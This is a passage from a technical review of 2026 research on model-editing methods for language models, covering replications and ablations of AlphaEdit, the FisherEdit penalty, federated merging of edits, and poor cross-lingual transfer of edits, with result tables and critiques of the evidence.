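On ZsRE, LOKI keeps only 1,000 dimensions of the null space, which removes most of each gradient. That alone, rather than the theorem, may explain why LOKI limits the damage. Eskandar and colleagues showed that W's null space is closer to AlphaEdit's than a random subspace is, but they did not test whether editing within a random 1,000-dimensional subspace would also prevent much of the damage.

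## June to November 2026: replications and ablations of AlphaEdit

In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan published an independent replication of AlphaEdit and extended it to newer models and longer runs. In October, ablations in *FisherEdit* showed that removing AlphaEdit's projector barely changes its editing scores over about 1,000 edits. Two more studies, from October and November, tested the method on edits that several parties make separately and on edits that must carry over to other languages.

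### The editing scores replicate, but the text does not

Suresh and Hariharan ran the released AlphaEdit code, changing only what was needed to resolve software dependencies, and made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On LLaMA3-8B with CounterFact, efficacy was 99.25%, generalisation 93.40% and specificity 68.96%. All nine CounterFact scores on the three original models are within about one point of those Fang and colleagues reported, and the ZsRE scores are within about two. The replication covers only AlphaEdit, so it does not confirm the method's lead over MEMIT, RECT or PRUNE.

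The generated text scored 8% to 15% lower on fluency than in the original paper, and roughly 3 to 15 times lower on consistency with related Wikipedia articles. The researchers read the output and found it incoherent.

They suspect the code that generates the text. It processes several prompts together and sets up its memory of the context according to the shortest one, which may misalign the longer prompts. Their table supports this, because the unedited models score just as badly, which means editing can't have caused the low scores. On LLaMA3, consistency was 3.55 before editing and 3.44 after it, and fluency did not fall at all.

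However, when Suresh and Hariharan switched to a standard generation function and ran the prompts one at a time, the unedited models' consistency rose towards the published values, while the edited models' consistency stayed low and their text remained incoherent. This suggests that editing did damage the models. Efficacy and specificity would miss such damage because they only compare the probabilities of given answers. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out either explanation.

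### Newer models: three successes and two failures

The same test on five models that the original paper did not cover gave very uneven results. Specificity is shown before and after editing.

| Model | CounterFact efficacy, unedited | CounterFact efficacy, edited | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 | 91.70 | 85.12 / 59.97 | 88.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 87.14 / 66.46 | 92.88 |
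| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 | 99.80 | 84.01 / 79.97 | 96.81 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.35 | 48.85 | 54.46 / 49.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 12.80 | 45.25 | 86.08 / 55.24 | 0.43 |

Qwen2.5-3B did best, and its specificity fell by only four points. Suresh and Hariharan hypothesize architectural causes for the Phi-3 and Gemma-2 results.

Phi-3 stores several weight matrices in fused form, for example one matrix for the queries, keys and values of its attention layers. The researchers suggest that this changes the internal representations, so that the editor locates the fact in the wrong place and computes its null space for irrelevant directions. This explanation is doubtful, because a fused matrix is several matrices stacked together and gives the same outputs. In addition, AlphaEdit changes only the second feed-forward matrix, which Phi-3 keeps separate.

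Even before editing, Phi-3 scores close to 50% on CounterFact, as a collapsed model does, although it writes fluent and accurate text. After "The capital of France is", it gave Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017. The model may be geared to conversation rather than to completing a bare sentence, as the researchers also suggest. Another possible reason is its tokenizer, which splits " Paris" into two tokens. The first is apparently a lone space, which the model would rarely produce at that point. In either case, the test cannot show whether an edit worked.

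Gemma-2's failure is more informative, because the unedited model gets the facts right. Suresh and Hariharan corrected an error in the scoring code that had first pushed its results to nearly zero. They attribute the remaining failure to a normalisation step that rescales the feed-forward output to a standard length before it is added to the residual stream. AlphaEdit assumes that a change in this output reaches the residual stream unaltered, but with normalisation, an edit that doubled the output would have no effect.

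The step could therefore weaken edits, but it does not break the guarantee for preserved keys, because if an update leaves the output at a key exactly unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too. If the update changes the output slightly, normalisation can enlarge that change when the original output has a small norm.

Results on Olmo-3 count against this explanation. It normalises its feed-forward output in the same place, yet AlphaEdit wrote 99.48% of the CounterFact edits into it in the *FisherEdit* tests. Poor settings may instead explain the Gemma-2 result. No published configuration existed for the new models, so Suresh and Hariharan chose the layers to edit by a rule of thumb, 15% to 30% of the way through the network.

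### An implausible recovery between 5,000 and 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan also extended the runs on four models. Each cell gives efficacy and specificity on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.25 / 68.96 | 49.02 / 49.49 | 69.35 / 52.86 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.45 / 66.46 | 48.24 / 46.72 | 47.51 / 44.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 / 66.05 | 49.22 / 51.31 | 48.48 / 51.84 |
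| GPT-J | 99.80 / 75.70 | 48.28 / 51.41 | 97.83 / 62.18 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models have the scores of a collapsed model. The researchers suggest that the null space may have filled up. But GPT-J scores 97.83% at 10,000 edits, and they cannot say whether the model recovered or the evaluation went wrong.

A real recovery is very unlikely. The reported standard errors show that each score covers all the edits made so far. Even if all of the last 5,000 edits succeeded, the final score would require more than 95% of the first 5,000 to be in place as well. Fewer than half of those first edits passed the test at 5,000 edits, and AlphaEdit has no mechanism for repairing earlier edits.

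The results on tests of general ability are also inconsistent with a collapse at 5,000 edits. The table gives LLaMA3-8B's F1 scores on MMLU, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
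| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

A model that scores 0.84 on XSTest and 0.52 on MMLU has not collapsed, so the CounterFact scores at 5,000 edits probably come from a faulty run or evaluation. LLaMA3's scores at 10,000 edits are more credible because they are close to those from two earlier studies. GPT-2 XL's scores at 10,000 edits remain doubtful because the same two studies measured an efficacy of roughly 90% for that model.

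The general-ability scores decline slowly at first, then faster after 5,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, LLaMA3's MMLU score is about what a model would get by always choosing the same letter, if the F1 score is an average over the four options. Its BoolQ score is lower than it would get by always giving the same answer, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

Suresh and Hariharan describe the XSTest result as an erosion of safe refusal behaviour. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, a model that treats every request the same way scores 0.33. LLaMA3's score stayed at exactly that value, so it had apparently lost the ability to tell the two kinds apart, though the score would be the same whether it answered everything or refused everything. The other three models started at about 0.4, so their scores had little room to fall.

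Testing only the edits would not have revealed that Llama3.2-3B had lost much of its general ability. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was 97.45%, but its MMLU score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.09 and its BoolQ score from 0.58 to 0.07.

### Removing the projector

*FisherEdit* uses ablations to test which part of AlphaEdit protects the model. The ablations used 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, so each edited layer received only 10 updates.

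The researchers first inspected the projector P. In LLaMA3, whose key space has 14,336 dimensions, P with the default threshold removes only the few dozen directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ has the largest eigenvalues. P is therefore almost the identity matrix and leaves most updates nearly unchanged. The same was true for every edited layer and for Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3.

A projector that removes only a few directions could still matter, because general text uses those directions most. A preserved key that lay almost entirely within them would get nearly full protection. The researchers therefore disabled the projector and kept everything else the same. On LLaMA3, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were almost the same with and without it over most of the range of λ they tried.

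Without P, the objective is

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

This contains information only about the new facts, the earlier edits and the size of the update, and none about general text. That is apparently enough to match AlphaEdit's editing scores in runs of this length. The comparison did not test general ability, so the evidence that the projector preserves little comes only from facts close to the edited ones.

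Next, they kept the projector and varied λ, the weight of the ridge term. Editing performance collapsed at λ = 10⁻⁵ and largely recovered at λ = 10. They conclude that regularisation is the main control on AlphaEdit's behaviour.

A very small λ is dangerous because it allows very large updates. Suppose an earlier edit uses nearly all of a new fact's key, leaving a component of only 0.01 in a free direction. With λ = 10⁻⁵, the best update writes 92% of the new edit. But it has to act through that tiny free component, so its norm is 83 times that of the residual. The output for any other key with a component of 0.1 in that direction would shift by more than 8 times the residual. With λ = 0.01, the update writes 50% of the edit, and its norm is only 0.7 times that of the residual.

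The measurements are consistent with this. At 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run. At 10⁻⁴, their size spiked occasionally, and at 10⁻³ and above it stayed bounded.

Once λ is large enough to prevent this, its exact value hardly matters. The table gives AlphaEdit's results on LLaMA3.

| λ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
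| 0.1 | 99.79 | 91.44 | 74.17 |
| 0.01 | 99.79 | 91.18 | 74.56 |
| 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |

Specificity falls slightly as λ increases, whereas it should rise if the ridge term were what preserved nearby facts. On Qwen2.5, however, it drops from about 66% to 62.55% at the smallest λ. The ridge term seems to prevent runaway updates rather than protect knowledge in proportion to λ. All of these experiments kept the history penalty, so they do not show how much of the stability it provides.

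Finally, the researchers lowered the eigenvalue threshold so that P removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. The extra directions carry information about the new facts as well as the preserved ones, so removing them makes the edits harder to write.

### FisherEdit weights the penalty by sensitivity

FisherEdit, the method that the researchers built on these findings, drops the projector and makes the ridge term selective. Some weights affect the model's predictions much more than others, so changing them should cost more. The objective becomes

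minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all entries of the update. Fᵢⱼ measures how sensitive the model is to weight Wᵢⱼ. To estimate it, the researchers ran 1,000 MMLU questions through the unedited model, computed the gradient of the prediction error with respect to each weight, and averaged the squared gradients. The result approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how strongly a model's output distribution responds to its parameters.

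The theoretical argument is that half the weighted sum approximates how much a small update changes the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 continual-learning method, is based on the same idea.

Because the penalty treats every entry separately, each row of the update has its own exact solution:

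δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹.

Here δᵢ and rᵢ are the i-th rows of the update and of the residual matrix R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of the sensitivities of that row's weights. Suppose a row has two weights with sensitivities 9 and 1, the key is (1, 1), the output should rise by 1, and λ is 0.1. The solution changes the sensitive weight by 0.09 and the other by 0.83, so the output rises by 0.92, or 92% of the intended edit. If both sensitivities were 1, each weight would change by 0.48.

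RECT also scores individual entries, but by the size of the change relative to the original weight, which need not reflect how much the model depends on that weight. FisherEdit, however, keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it penalises each change separately and, unlike MEMIT's penalty, can't account for two changes that cancel out on general text.

*FisherEdit* compares its method with AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE on the 975 CounterFact edits, applied in batches of 100. Each table cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity under the pairwise rule.

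| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | 33.9 / 36.9 / 70.1 | 36.2 / 40.6 / 65.9 | 36.7 / 39.9 / 68.4 |
| PRUNE | 35.5 / 37.5 / 67.9 | 37.3 / 40.9 / 65.5 | 36.0 / 38.7 / 69.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 / 90.2 / 73.3 | 100.0 / 64.2 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 75.8 / 72.8 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 / 90.9 / 75.7 | 99.9 / 71.1 / 66.7 | 99.4 / 79.5 / 73.3 |

RECT and PRUNE seem to have written very little, rather than made the models collapse. Their scores on Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3 are within about five points of those for GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and also failed to write most of the edits here. PRUNE's three scores on Qwen2.5 are identical to ROME's, as they would be if PRUNE ran on top of ROME and found no singular value large enough to shrink. This table is poor evidence about what either method can do, since RECT wrote about two thirds of 2,000 edits in the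 first comparison on LLaMA3.

FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit is small. On LLaMA3, its average across the three scores is 1.1 points higher, and tuning AlphaEdit's λ reduces the gap to 0.3 points. When the researchers repeated the LLaMA3 test with three edit orders, FisherEdit's generalisation was 2.5 points higher. Specificity was almost equal, at 73.9% compared with 73.8%, which is a weak result for a penalty meant to preserve knowledge.

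The gain was larger on RippleEdits, a dataset that also checks other facts about the edited subject. On Olmo-3, specificity was 42.3% with FisherEdit and 33.4% with AlphaEdit. In one example, an edit changed a man's occupation to "unemployed". With FisherEdit, the model still gave his gender as male, but with AlphaEdit it answered "unknown" for both his occupation and his gender. Facts about one subject have almost the same key, so no projector can separate them. A penalty that varies from row to row can at least reduce how much of the edit is written into the most sensitive outputs.

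The researchers also tested whether the sensitivities themselves matter by setting them all to 1, which lowered specificity on LLaMA3 from 75.7% to 72.2%. This may also have changed the overall strength of the penalty, since squared gradients are usually far below 1 and the paper describes no rescaling. In a cleaner test, they replaced only the top 1% of sensitivities with the layer's median, which lowered specificity by 1.65 points.

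The model kept more of its general ability with FisherEdit. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. Perplexity rose more with AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE. With AlphaEdit and RECT, the model also got worse at programming and graduate-level science questions. The science questions may favour FisherEdit because they are multiple-choice, like the MMLU questions used to compute the sensitivities, but this concern does not apply to programming or perplexity.

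### Why the projector matters in some tests and not in others

These ablations seem to contradict the results for EvoEdit and BetaEdit, where an updated projector kept LLaMA3 editable through 10,000 edits, but the experiments tested different projectors. The one in the *FisherEdit* ablation covers only general text, and at the default threshold it blocks only a few dozen directions. The projectors in EvoEdit and BetaEdit also block changes along the keys of earlier edits.

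The near-identity projector also helps explain the leakage Liu and colleagues measured. If P removes very little, outputs at the preserved keys will drift almost as much as they would without it. Earlier edits occupy far fewer directions than general text, so they are easier to project away from.

The length of the runs matters as much. BetaEdit refreshes its projector every 1,000 edits, so a run of 975 edits would end before the projector included any earlier edits. On LLaMA3 with CounterFact, AlphaEdit performed about as well as BetaEdit at 300 edits and EvoEdit at 2,000, and fell far behind them only in longer runs.

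The two experiments also differ in batch size. The ablation without a projector made only 10 updates per layer, which left little opportunity for interference between updates to build up. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time and made up to 10,000 updates.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. AlphaEdit's fixed projector adds little to editing performance in short runs with large batches, while projecting away from earlier edits helps in long runs. No published experiment has yet removed the fixed projector, the history penalty and the ridge term one by one over 10,000 single edits. Such an experiment would show whether the fixed projector ever becomes useful.

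FisherEdit itself would be hard to test at that length. For every row of the matrix, it solves a system with one equation for each current and past edit. At the 10,000th edit, each batch would take about 160 times as much computation as at the 1,000th. The researchers list longer sequences as future work.

### Merging edits that several parties made separately

*FedAlphaEdit*, also from October 2026, examines merging separate updates instead of applying them one after another. Several institutions, such as hospitals, each compute an update on their own copy of a model, and a server merges the updates without seeing the underlying facts. An existing method, CollabEdit, does this for MEMIT by multiplying each institution's update by a matrix weight and adding the results. The weights cancel the inverse in MEMIT's formula, so the sum equals the update that MEMIT would compute from all the facts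 together.

With AlphaEdit, the same weights no longer cancel, so the merged update distorts the edits. The weights also push the update out of the null space. For example, suppose the preserved key is (1, 0), one row of a party's update is (0, 1), and the weight matrix has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). The update row has no effect at the preserved key, but multiplying it by the weight matrix gives (0.2, 0.6), which shifts the output there by 0.2. Preservation is guaranteed only if the weights commute with the projector, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

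Plain averaging satisfies this condition, because its weights are just numbers. But with ten parties, it shrinks every edit to about a tenth of its size.

FedAlphaEdit replaces the weights with ones that match AlphaEdit's formula. Let Aᵢ be the sum of kkᵀ over party i's current and earlier edits. Each party sends its update Δᵢ together with the matrix PAᵢP, and the server computes

Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + λI)] (Σ PAᵢP + λI)⁻¹.

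Each term in the first sum reduces to RᵢKᵢᵀP, the part of AlphaEdit's formula before the inverse. The result therefore equals the update AlphaEdit would compute from the pooled facts, provided that all parties compute their keys from the same model state.

The main test split 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties.

| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Share of the update's norm outside the null space |
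|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, all facts together | 97.08 | 64.43 | about 0% |
| AlphaEdit, CollabEdit's weights | 79.69 | 60.24 | 14% |
| AlphaEdit, plain average | 31.23 | 77.16 | about 0% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.67 | 66.38 | about 0% |

With CollabEdit's weights, efficacy fell as the number of parties grew, from 93.80% with two to 87.28% with five and 79.69% with ten. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss with ten parties was only 4.75 points.

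FedAlphaEdit's efficacy remains 2.4 points below the pooled result because the assumption of a common state fails when an editor changes several layers. Each party's edits to the lower layers alter the keys it computes for the upper ones. When the researchers edited only one layer, the difference fell to 0.1 points.

CollabEdit's old weights would fail even without the projection. They are designed for MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys, but AlphaEdit's formula has a ridge term in its place, so the two would not cancel. For any editor of this kind, the merging rule has to match the formula that produced the updates.

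Sending PAᵢP does not guarantee privacy either. The researchers acknowledge that if a party has made only a few edits, the server can recover the projected directions of those edits' keys from this matrix.

### Edits that do not carry over into other languages

A correction made in English should also change the model's answer in Hindi. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, from November 2026, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with CounterFact edits in batches of 50. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 96.99% in English, the language of the edits. The first column of figures below gives its efficacy in four other languages. The other two columns come from an analysis of ROME, whose formula is simpler.

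| Language | AlphaEdit efficacy | Share of the English update that arrives (α) | Missing perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.61 | 0.212 | 0.913 |
| Chinese | 57.86 | 0.086 | 0.966 |
| Hindi | 58.74 | 0.025 | 0.901 |
| Urdu | 54.08 | 0.015 | 0.882 |

The mechanism follows from the formula for interference between edits. An English edit with residual r₁ shifts the output at the same subject's key in another language by αr₁, where α depends on the overlap between the two keys. Overlap is harmful when the second key belongs to a different fact, but here it is how the edit carries over to the other language. Hindi and Urdu keys have almost no overlap with the English ones.

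Even complete overlap would not be enough, because an edit made directly in Hindi would write its own residual, r₂, which usually points in a different direction from r₁. The researchers split r₂ into parts parallel and perpendicular to r₁. An English edit writes only along r₁, so it cannot supply the perpendicular part. The table's last column gives the length of the perpendicular part as a multiple of the length of r₁, and it is close to 1 in every language. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced it only to between 0.77 and 0.80.

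AlphaEdit's projection cannot fix this mismatch, because it acts on keys and the mismatch is in the values. It could even reduce the transfer by removing directions that the keys of both languages share, but this effect is probably small at the default threshold of 0.02, where the projector removes very little.

To test the two causes separately, the researchers fine-tuned the model so that the same subject had similar hidden states in different languages. The share α rose to between 0.52 and 0.86, but the perpendicular part stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. ROME's efficacy rose from 46.70% to 59.22% in Urdu and from 33.59% to 39.51% in Chinese. It hardly changed in Hindi and fell from 72.62% to 61.17% in German. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a multilingual natural language inference test by 4 to 8 points.

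This supports the claim that matching keys is not sufficient, but the ROME results are unreliable. ROME's efficacy was only 50.78% in English, lower than in German, although it normally edits single facts almost perfectly. The AlphaEdit scores are stronger evidence that edits transfer poorly, since those edits clearly succeeded in English. They still use the pairwise rule, so a score near 50% in Urdu could mean that half the edits transferred or that the model gave neither answer a clearly higher probability.
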